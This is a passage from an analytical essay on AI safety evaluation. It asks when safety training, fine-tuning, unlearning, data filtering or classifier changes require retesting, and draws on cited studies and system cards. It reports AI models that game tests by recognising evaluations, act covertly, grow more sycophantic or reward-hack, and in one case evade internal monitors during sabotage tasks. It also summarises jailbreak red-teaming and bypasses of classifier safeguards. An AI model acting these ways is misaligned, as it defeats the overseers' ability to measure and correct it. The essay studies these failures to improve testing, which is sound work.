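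Some preventive methods have the same weakness. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that makes bad behaviour look requested, so that the model is less likely to adopt it generally. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on data that, without inoculation, led GPT-4.1 to call itself Hitler in 31 per cent of answers to questions with a particular formatting request. With inoculation, most of their models did so in 1 per cent of answers or fewer. But the rate rose to nearly 100 per cent when the test included the inoculation prompt. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the persona back in many answers.

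A second inoculation prompt worked much better. In another experiment, training a model on its own answers reduced the problem, though not reliably across models. Anthropic has used inoculation prompting to train its production models, so these results are relevant in practice. They suggest that a developer who uses such a prompt should test the finished model with that prompt, with a similar one and with its opposite.

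### A fix that strengthened another fault

Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer when irrelevant details of a question change. Developers can use it to make models less easily swayed by a user's opinion. They ask a question plainly, record the model's answer, and train the model to give that answer even when the user adds a misleading hint. Nobody has to write the correct answers because the model supplies them.

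Consistency training works only if the model's answer to the plain question was good. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters one of four faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training, in 602 runs altogether. The largest effects came from two methods that build consistency directly into the training objective, one working on the model's answers and the other on its internal activity. The figures are average changes in the rate of bad behaviour, in percentage points.

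| Planted fault | Training on answers | Training on internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Reliance on misleading patterns | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The sycophancy test gave the model a wrong answer to a simple arithmetic problem and asked whether that answer was right. Models that already tended to agree became more likely to do so, probably because their own sycophantic answers had become the training targets. The increase after training on answers was less certain because it varied a lot between runs.

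A developer who was fixing reward hacking and tested only for that would have reported a great success. A test with twenty wrong sums might have been enough to reveal a large rise in sycophancy. Testing with harmful requests, such as those in the StrongREJECT benchmark, would also have been useful. The average StrongREJECT score for harmful compliance rose from almost 0 to 0.113, out of a maximum of 1, and it rose in 489 of the 494 runs that the researchers compared.

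The sycophancy result probably doesn't apply to most released models. In a comparison using Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions but had almost no average effect on versions already trained to follow instructions. Earlier work on ordinary models had found that consistency training reduced sycophancy. Consistency training apparently can help one model and harm another, so a good result on an earlier model doesn't justify skipping the test on a newer one.

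### Evaluation awareness as a side effect

These behavioural tests all rely on the assumption that the model behaves in the test roughly as it would in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes that assumption less reliable. If safety training makes a model better at recognising tests, its scores can improve more than its behaviour in ordinary use does.

A simple calculation shows the size of the possible error. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test. Let p be its rate of bad behaviour when it does, and q its rate when it does not. The measured rate is then:

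measured rate = a × p + (1 − a) × q

Suppose the model recognises 20 per cent of test runs as tests, and misbehaves in 2 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the others. The measured rate of misbehaviour is 8.4 per cent. After safety training, the model recognises 70 per cent of test runs, but misbehaves at the same rates as before in recognised and unrecognised runs. The measured rate falls by almost half, to 4.4 per cent, yet the model still misbehaves in 10 per cent of conversations with users, which it doesn't mistake for tests.

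Something like this may have happened when Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking rules (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models took fewer covert actions in their tests when they reasoned about being evaluated. It concludes that part of the improvement after such training may reflect awareness of the test. How much of the improvement was real is unclear, but the training may well have improved behaviour in ordinary use too.

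The same paper cites a large increase in voiced awareness after reinforcement learning aimed at capability, with no anti-scheming training, so safety training is not the only possible cause. The paper also cites contrary evidence from Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), who inserted statements into the reasoning of open models and found that voiced awareness had only a limited effect on the models' behaviour in benchmarks. The size of the problem seems to vary between models, so a developer has to measure it on the model it is updating.

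A quick check for test awareness is to read the model's reasoning and count how often it mentions a test. Chen and colleagues did this in their ten-behaviour experiment, where the auditor rated signs of awareness and the researchers rejected any version that showed more of them than the original. This catches a model that starts to say it suspects a test, but would miss one that recognises a test and doesn't mention it.

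A model recognising a test without saying so is a realistic concern. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Deckenbach and colleagues, who found that training a model on information about evaluations can make it score as safer even if it never mentions being tested. In the paper's own model, training suppressed such remarks, but the model remained about as good at recognising a test as before. Safety training could have a similar effect if its examples closely resemble the prompts in safety tests, though that is a guess.

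A better check compares behaviour on obvious tests with behaviour on material that is hard to tell from ordinary use. Prompts from real conversations, like those Yuan and colleagues used, are a good source of such material. If an update improves scores on obvious tests much more than on realistic ones, the developer should not count the difference as a safety gain. This check doesn't require access to the model's reasoning, but it is harder to do for agent tasks because a convincing imitation of a company's computer systems takes a lot of work to build.

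### Whether behaviour tests are enough

None of these experiments found that safety training gave a model a new dangerous ability. A developer could therefore argue that changes in propensity call for behaviour tests but give no reason to repeat the dangerous capability tests. This is largely right, since a virology exam on a helpful-only model would not have revealed over-refusal, sycophancy or malicious answers in Python format. Africa and Mani recommend attacking a model with test prompts after consistency training as well as before it, which would test its behaviour and safeguards.

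The reply has two exceptions. The first is a model that has become better at recognising tests. It might also underperform on capability tests, so results from before the change may be more trustworthy than new ones, and any later capability test needs stronger elicitation. The second is a change like safe-completion training, which alters how much information the product gives people about dangerous subjects and so requires new safeguard tests.

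Accepting the reply also means giving up a complete exemption, because the developer has agreed to test something after every safety change. The tests need not be slow or expensive. Chen and colleagues' three capability tests took minutes on one chip. The researchers scored 340 versions of the 32-billion-parameter model in a week, about one every half hour, using 548 audit conversations for each version. Tests on a frontier model would cost more, and agent tasks take longer, but the delay would probably be hours or days instead of weeks.

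Deciding what to test is harder. Developers who test only for the side effects they expect will miss ones like those in these experiments, where a fix for deception made models worse at following instructions and a fix for reward hacking made them more sycophantic. A fixed set of tests, run after every change whatever its purpose, would have caught most of these effects if it had included innocent requests, unusual formats and agent tasks. It could not catch failures that nobody has written a test for yet. Chen and colleagues expect some of these failures to appear first in the most capable models, and a developer is more likely to find those by watching how people use the model after release.

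## Experiments on whether safety training survives later modification

A developer can test a model thoroughly after a safety change and still know little about the versions other people will make from it. Customers and researchers often fine-tune released models for their own purposes, such as tutoring schoolchildren. They can do this in two ways, which give the developer very different amounts of control.

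With a fine-tuning service, the customer uploads examples, the developer trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer uses that copy through the developer's servers. The developer keeps the weights, so it can screen the examples, mix in safety data and test the copy before the customer can use it. If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone can download them and train the model on their own machines. The developer cannot see or undo what they do, or make them run a safety classifier. Few of these people would have to reassess the result under the EU rules, so the original developer's assessment may be the only one.

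### Harmless fine-tuning and lost refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody is trying to remove them. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open model from Meta, on their own machines. The training data were Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of ordinary requests and answers, and for Llama also a set about images. Before and after training, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions, had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5, and measured the percentage that received the worst rating.

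| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Images | 0 | 18.8 |

Training on deliberately harmful data weakened refusals far more, but the results from harmless data matter more here because any honest customer might use something similar. Refusals about malware and fraud weakened more than most, so a developer who tested only questions about weapons could have missed much of the loss. When Qi and colleagues mixed safety examples into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses fell from 31.8 per cent to between 20 and 22 per cent, which was still about four times the rate before fine-tuning.

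One possible explanation is that learning new material overwrites some of the earlier safety training. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), a later study by Canada's National Research Council, gives this some support. It compared a small model trained on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions with the same model trained on the datasets' original answers. The model trained on its own answers was much less harmful, which suggests that new content causes most of the loss of safety.

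Their main interest was how far the safety scores can be trusted. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on both datasets, repeating each run five times with a different random seed (a number that controls chance details of training, such as the order of the examples). Harmful compliance rose substantially in every case, but the size of the increase depended partly on the seed. After four passes through the Dolly data, one seed could produce a Llama model that complied with 73 per cent of 440 unsafe instructions, and another seed one that complied with 82 per cent. The same finished model could also refuse an offensive request on one attempt and comply on the next.

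This instability is a problem for an exemption based on effect. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a safety update has made refusals easier to lose, so it gives the old and new versions the same harmless fine-tuning and compares them. A range of 9 points over five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of almost 6 points, so the developer could easily miss a real loss of 5 points. Averaging five runs of each version reduces the standard deviation of the difference to about 2.5 points, which makes a 5-point loss fairly easy to detect.

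The range comes from the most extreme case in the study, and larger models may vary less. It is unclear how much safety training the two models had before they were modified. Fraser and colleagues describe both as instruction-tuned, but they link to versions without the "Instruct" label that Meta and Mistral give their tuned models.

The same team fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service. The tuned model was safer on average than the original, though results varied widely between runs. According to the service's log, OpenAI checked the new model against its usage policies before making it available. The researchers suspect that OpenAI also added other safeguards, but they could not see them. When the tuned model did answer, some of its answers were more offensive than any from the original. Hosted models can apparently keep their refusals through customer training, but here OpenAI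 was testing every tuned copy, which is itself a form of reassessment.

### The worst-case study of gpt-oss

When anyone can retrain a model's weights, the refusal rate of the released version is weak evidence of how the model will behave after retraining. OpenAI therefore based its assessment of gpt-oss-120b on the malicious fine-tuning described earlier. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with expert staff and millions of dollars for computing, who could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of further training.

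Researchers first made a version of the model that refused almost no unsafe requests but answered general science questions about as well as before. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible at biology and another at hacking.

Biology scores rose considerably. On long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused them all, while the maliciously trained version beat the approximate expert score of 20 per cent. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI had judged its o3 model to be below the company's "High" threshold. The maliciously trained version scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical know-how and lower on the other three internal tests. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points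 ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528, an open model, with web browsing.

Training hardly changed the hacking scores. The trained version scored slightly higher on professional-level security puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. None of the models completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so training could not raise its scores by removing refusals. In biology, by contrast, most of the gain came from the loss of refusals and from web browsing.

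According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this training had not brought the model to "High" in either area. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open models and found that on most biology tests, one of them already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add at most a little to the biological capabilities available to the public.

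The evidence supports that conclusion reasonably well for a mid-2025 model, but less well as an upper limit, because the training sets were small, the tools were basic and most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. The other open models did not get the same malicious training, so the study probably overstates gpt-oss's lead. Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on such comparisons, because a series of open models, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach the "High" threshold without any one standing out.

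If OpenAI had later trained gpt-oss to refuse more and published the new weights, it would probably have learned very little from repeating the study, because the study had already assumed that an attacker would remove the refusals. For the same reason, the extra refusals could not have lowered the study's estimate of the risk.

### Unlearning

If refusals are easy to remove, a developer might prefer to delete the dangerous knowledge itself. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as facts useful for making a weapon, while keeping everything else. If it worked, the developer could claim that the model had actually become less capable in that area.

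Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test of whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model or only hides it. They split the supposedly deleted facts into unrelated groups, retrained the model on most of the groups, and tested it on the rest. Retraining on one group does not teach the model the facts in another. For example, the year of one historical event does not reveal the year of another. If the model improves on the facts left out of retraining, it must have kept them.

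The researchers applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B. For facts the model had learned in pre-training, its accuracy after retraining was at least 88 per cent of what the original model achieved after the same retraining, so most of the knowledge had survived unlearning. The ratio slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing alone gives about 25 per cent on four-option questions. For example, if the original model scores 60 per cent and the unlearned model recovers to 53, the ratio is 88 per cent, but the unlearned model has regained 28 of the 35 points above guessing, or 80 per cent.

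Facts taught by fine-tuning were easier to delete. Deeb and Roger taught the model the birth years of invented people and then tried to remove them. With two of the three methods, the ratio after retraining stayed below 35 per cent, which is little better than guessing. This is somewhat encouraging for a developer whose safety data, such as expert notes on virology, accidentally taught a model something dangerous. But the result comes from a single dataset, and the third method did not delete these facts either. Researchers who test unlearning on recently taught facts may also overestimate how well it works on older ones.

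The test cannot prove that a fact is gone, since each fact could be hidden in a different way. It also does not work for skills such as programming, where practice on one problem helps with the next. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum still described unlearning as exploratory, noting that training on a small dataset might restore the deleted knowledge and that a model might infer it from related facts that remained.

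### Filtering the main training data

A developer can also avoid teaching the model dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter dropped any document with two or more terms from a list, which removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents. A looser version used a classifier to restore some harmless documents late in training. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did about as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

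The team then trained the models on the kind of text it had filtered out, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Filtering largely kept the models from learning this material, and its protection lasted more than ten times as long as that of earlier methods applied after pre-training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that tries to scramble a finished model's processing of dangerous topics.

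These results are much better than those for unlearning, but they come from small models. The team had trained them only until the unfiltered one got about half of a multiple-choice biology test right. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and continuing it would have cost little more. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be harder for an attacker to get than computing power, since the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to create.

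Filtering also limited only what the models could answer from memory. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. An attacker with a search tool may therefore not need to retrain the model, although someone who can find the passage already has much of the information.

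Partially filtering pre-training data may achieve very little. OpenAI had roughly halved several of the biology-related datasets used to pre-train gpt-oss. After Wallace and colleagues trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini not to refuse requests, the two models did about equally well in biology, even though o4-mini had not had the same data reduction.

Filtering is part of the main training, so a developer cannot add it to a finished model as a safety update. The developer has to train a new model, which needs its own full assessment. An exemption for safety-motivated changes would therefore not cover the most durable protection in these experiments.

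### Keeping the exemption but losing the credit

The ease of removing refusals does not rule out an exemption for capability tests if the developer ran the original test without safeguards. Someone who later removes the safeguards returns the model roughly to the state that the developer tested.

The earlier notation makes this more precise. Suppose that undoing the safety change costs r and restores the original model, M0. An attacker with a budget of B who starts from the safer model, M1, can spend r on undoing the change and the rest on M0. Together with the earlier bound, this gives:

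C(M0, B − r) ≤ C(M1, B) ≤ C(M0, B + s)

Suppose, for illustration, that the safety change costs $20,000, undoing it costs $1,000, and the attacker has $2 million. The most the attacker can get from the safer model is then between what they could get from the original by spending $1.999 million and what they could get by spending $2.02 million. Because of the upper limit, the developer can rely on its old capability result. The lower limit means that the change has made almost no difference to the danger from a determined attacker who has the weights. Both limits are approximate, because in practice the restored model will differ a little from the original.

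Suppose a model scores 40 without refusals on a test where a score of 60 indicates dangerous capability, and refusal training lowers the released version's score to 5. The developer can keep using the score of 40, with its margin, instead of running a new capability test, but cannot present the 5 as a measure of the risk of publishing the weights. If the score without refusals had been 65, refusal training could not have made publication safe.

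Most people never retrain a model, and refusals discourage misuse by those who use the official version. But Wallace and colleagues point out that "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public, and a person with no technical skill can download one. Refusals therefore don't justify a lower estimate of deliberate misuse. They do protect ordinary users who never wanted a harmful answer, which is a reason to include them even in an open model.

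The developer of a hosted model can claim more credit, because users can retrain it only through a service the developer controls. The amount depends on safeguard tests, including tests after customer fine-tuning if the developer offers it. A developer that publishes a filtered model can also claim some credit, since restoring the missing knowledge takes considerable effort. But it should claim protection only against attacks about as strong as those it has tried, and a small model's resistance to 10,000 steps of training does not guarantee that a large model would resist as well.

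### When later training adds new skill

Later training can also take a model well beyond the state that the developer tested. For example, the biology version of gpt-oss improved partly by learning to use a web browser better, and a test that only removed refusals would have missed that gain. But an attacker could have taught the original model the same skill, so the gain does not depend on a later safety change, and repeating the limited test after such a change would miss it again. Including training on the dangerous task in the first test would fix this. Published weights also remain available for years, which strengthens the case for repeating that fuller test at intervals.

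Honest users can also change a model in ways that its developer did not test. For example, a university laboratory might download a model whose developer filtered virology out of the training data, then train it on several thousand virology papers to help with vaccine research. The developer's low score no longer applies to the laboratory's version, and probably nobody is obliged to test that version. A developer that relies on a model's lack of knowledge should therefore test the model before release with that knowledge supplied, both in the prompt and through further training. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try restoring the documents filtered out of gpt-oss's training data, and that doing so might have raised its scores.

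A safety change that makes a model learn faster is a harder case. For example, training on long, careful explanations of why a request is dangerous might help a model make better use of expert material later. The upper limit in the inequality still holds if s includes the full cost of producing those explanations, but an ordinary test before and after the change would not reveal the faster learning. None of these studies compared how fast a model picks up a dangerous skill before and after refusal training. A developer could check by giving both versions the same short training on harmless biology problems. If the new version improves much faster, the developer should repeat the worst-case test, even if both versions started with the same score.

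## Safety classifiers added around an unchanged model

Adding a safety classifier doesn't change the model's weights, so it avoids most of the side effects of refusal training. The model can't lose mathematical skill, become more sycophantic or start learning faster. Unchanged weights give developers their best case for an exemption, at least from repeating capability tests. But the protection depends on the classifier and its settings, and developers adjust those often.

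### How a classifier decides what to block

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system Anthropic built to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It uses two classifiers, each a language model fine-tuned for this job. The input classifier scores how likely each user message is to be harmful. If the score is too high, the system refuses before the main model answers. Otherwise the main model starts writing, and after every token the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If that estimate gets too high, the system stops the answer.

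The classifiers learn from examples based on a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permits explanations of high-school chemistry but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A helpful-only model writes requests and answers of both kinds, and the developers add translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks. To cover a new danger, they can rewrite the list and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

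The threshold is the score at which the system blocks a request. Wherever the developer sets it, some attacks will score below it and some innocent requests above it. These invented figures are for a day with 1,000 attacks and a million innocent requests.

| Threshold | Attacks missed | Innocent requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 20,000 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 4,000 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 500 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 blocks 3,500 fewer harmless requests but lets through 60 more attacks. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm one missed attack could do.

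Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and chose the one that caught the most known jailbreaks while keeping wrongful refusals within fixed limits. For example, the refusal rate in one collection of longer conversations could rise by no more than half a percentage point.

### Why capability results carry over

In the earlier notation, M0 and M1 have the same weights, so C(M1, B) = C(M0, B) without the classifier, and no s is needed to allow for further training. Adding a classifier therefore uses none of the safety margin, whereas each safety change in the earlier example used 2 points. A developer could add ten classifiers and still rely on the same capability result, although it would eventually have to repeat the test as elicitation methods improved.

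The original result must come from a test without the classifier. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5's cyber safeguards intervened in 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can write attacks on flaws in browser software. With the safeguards off, the same weights captured an average of 10.75 of the test's 16 flags, compared with 5.56 for Claude Opus 4.8. A score with the safeguards on would have been a poor measure of what the weights could do.

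Behavioural results carry over less completely. When one of Fable 5's new classifiers triggers in Anthropic's apps, an Opus model answers instead, so users get a mixture of two models' behaviour. At launch, Anthropic inferred from its tests of Mythos 5 that Fable 5 would be about as well aligned, because the underlying model is the same. That inference is reasonable for the answers Fable 5 writes itself, but separate tests of the two models don't cover what happens when one takes over a task from the other halfway through, so a developer also needs to test the combined product. Anthropic's system card includes some investigations with Fable 5's safeguards on.

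### Attack success, refusals and cost

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of their system, and about 183 actively participated. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on most questions in a dangerous subject. No submitted attack got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. An error in how the team had deployed the classifier made one report initially look like a success. A safeguard test therefore has to cover the whole product as well as the classifier.

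The early version was also far too strict to sell because it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The team then built a more practical version to block content about chemical weapons. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7 per cent, and it wrongly refused more chemistry questions.

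These are good results, but the 3,000 hours of human attacks and the small increase in refusals come from different versions of the system. The researchers tested the practical version, which had the small increase in refusals, only with automated attacks. They had changed the classifiers, the thresholds and the list of forbidden content, and the system now guarded a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the result from human testing could not be assumed to apply.

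The next generation of classifiers needed much less compute. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first replaced the input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. They then split the screening into two stages. The first stage checks every conversation and sends suspicious ones to a second classifier that uses more compute. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on the guarded model's internal activity, which adds almost no compute. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of real traffic to the second stage.

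The researchers counted a flaw as high-risk if an attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | High-risk flaws per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036 |
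| Final version | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050 |

The final version greatly reduces the computing required, but the evidence that it is harder to attack is weaker than the table suggests. Testers found 13 high-risk flaws in about 695,000 attempts on the previous generation and one in about 198,000 attempts on the final version. If the two systems were equally hard to attack, there would still be about a 15 per cent chance of finding no more than one of the 14 flaws in the final version. Testing conditions also differed somewhat. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how much protection improved.

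The choice of testers also affected the results for the two-stage system. Nobody in the paid testing programme found a universal jailbreak, but expert testers outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer that relied on the programme alone would have overestimated the system's protection.

### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same weights, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners, and Fable 5, which has additional classifiers, went to the public. Anthropic chose which version to test based on the question each test was meant to answer.

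| Test | Version tested |
|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming and uplift trials on biological and chemical weapons | Earlier helpful-only version |
| Automated tests on known biological weapons | Earlier helpful-only version |
| Automated tests on novel biological weapons | Final Mythos 5 |
| Cyber capability | Mythos 5 with safeguards off |
| Strength of cyber safeguards | Fable 5, or Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards |
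| Harmful and innocent requests | Both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |

This division is largely right. Its main weakness, which is unrelated to the classifiers, is that Anthropic did not directly compare the earlier helpful-only version with the final Mythos 5, though it expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar.

In the UK AI Security Institute's capability tests, early checkpoints of Mythos 5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, the same rate as an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. That finding applies to these weights whatever classifiers Anthropic puts around them. The institute also tested the launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Within hours it obtained answers to some single harmful questions. After about two more days it sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete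 long tasks. These interim findings about the safeguards apply only to the version in place in June.

Other testers got different results. An outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single cyber requests, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. Anthropic's automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5 per cent of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57 per cent for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. A developer that tried only the public jailbreaks after an update could have reported that the safeguards stopped every attack.

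### Why Fable 5 was suspended and what Anthropic retested

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

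Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every other model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration. It concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work and none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

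Anthropic's announcement describes no new uplift trials or other capability tests of Fable 5 itself. None seem necessary, because the new classifier could not have made the weights more capable. The safeguard tests were necessary, but the published evidence from them is fairly thin. The 99 per cent figure covers one known technique and doesn't show how well the classifier handles variations of it. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier blocked more harmless coding and debugging requests, but it didn't say how many more.

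### Updates that can weaken protection

Some classifier changes cannot let through more attacks. If a developer lowers the blocking threshold and changes nothing else, or adds a classifier that can only block more requests, the system still blocks everything it blocked before. The developer needs to check how many harmless requests the system now refuses, but has little reason to repeat a long safeguard test.

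This reasoning fails if the new classifier can overrule an older one. The final system in Cunningham and colleagues' study weights the probe's score at 55 per cent and the second classifier's at 45 per cent. Suppose a system with these weights blocks any conversation that scores above zero. The probe alone would block a conversation it scored at 2, but if the second classifier scores it at −3, the combined score is −0.25 and the conversation goes through. Adding the second classifier can therefore correct the probe's false positives, but it can also let through harmful conversations that the probe would have blocked.

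Replacing a classifier to save money can also affect protection. Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage system had about the same rate of high-risk flaws as the exchange classifier before it and used less than a fifth as much computing power, but testers found those flaws faster on average. A developer that looked only at the rate would have missed this.

Developers also change classifiers to block fewer innocent requests. Anthropic had given Fable 5 an unusually large "safety margin", deliberately blocking many requests that were probably harmless. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed this margin in August. It rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts and retrained the classifier, reducing the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Anthropic says it verified that the new version would still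 generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no figures for attacks missed before and after the change.

Nobody can tell from the fall in blocked requests whether protection changed. In the invented example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 reduces wrongful blocks by about 88 per cent and quadruples missed attacks. A more accurate classifier could reduce wrongful blocks as much without missing any more attacks. To find out which has happened, a developer has to run the same attacks, including some it did not use in training, against the old and new versions. Improved accuracy may well explain most of Anthropic's result, but an outsider can't confirm that from the 85 per cent figure.

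The rules that safety classifiers enforce sometimes change. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced in September that the next model would be allowed to search for software vulnerabilities, but not to write code to exploit them. Finding vulnerabilities was a large part of what led to Fable 5's suspension in June. Partly because of the new policy, the cyber safeguards now intervene about 60 per cent less often in coding sessions. Anthropic had the new safeguards retested, including by two outside organisations, and found no evidence of a critical jailbreak. An old test that counted every discovered vulnerability as a failure would no longer match the company's policy, so comparing its results from before and after the change would be misleading.

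### Languages, formats and standing instructions

A classifier may work well on the material its developer tested and poorly elsewhere. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with ordinary harmful requests in seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean, which leaves out most of the world's languages. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their human testing covered only a chatbot with preset questions. Fable 5 often works through long tasks with tools, and the UK AI Security Institute had to adapt its methods substantially to test it on such tasks.

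A classifier that reads only final answers will miss sensitive material that appears elsewhere. Anthropic found a few cases in which a summary of Mythos 5's reasoning included such material, though the final answer correctly left it out. If a developer starts showing users a new kind of output, it should check that the classifier covers it, even if it has changed neither the classifier nor the model.

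Standing instructions, which a developer places before every conversation, can change behaviour more than a classifier does. In Anthropic's longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 responded appropriately 58 per cent of the time without the instructions used on Claude.ai and 96 per cent with them. The instructions also raised the model's refusal rate for innocent requests across all topics from 0.01 to 0.49 per cent. Anthropic updates its instructions and classifiers on a different schedule from its models, and calls its Fable 5 results a "point-in-time snapshot".

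### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the two larger GPT-5.6 models have classifiers that monitor their internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. The company says the cyber safeguards on the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, though they also inconvenience some innocent users. When OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks without its full set of safeguards, Sol did about as well as its predecessors. Much of the added protection therefore seems to come from the safeguards rather than the model's own refusals, so a change to the classifiers could remove it.

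GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to divide into a model and its safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks better and to refuse more when the company has flagged a user as potentially high risk. The flag is outside the weights, so OpenAI could change which users it flags without repeating its capability tests. But Astra's response to the flag was trained into the weights, and retraining that response would change the model.

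OpenAI also monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever it uses tools for customers. But Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when researchers instructed it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. A monitor that worked well on Sol may therefore work less well on Astra, so the developer has to retest even an unchanged monitor when the model changes.

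OpenAI's jailbreak testing routine is a sensible minimum for classifier updates too. OpenAI checks Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier testing, then runs new automated attacks. The old attacks show whether a known weakness has returned, and the new ones may reveal weaknesses the update introduced.

### When a classifier justifies wider access

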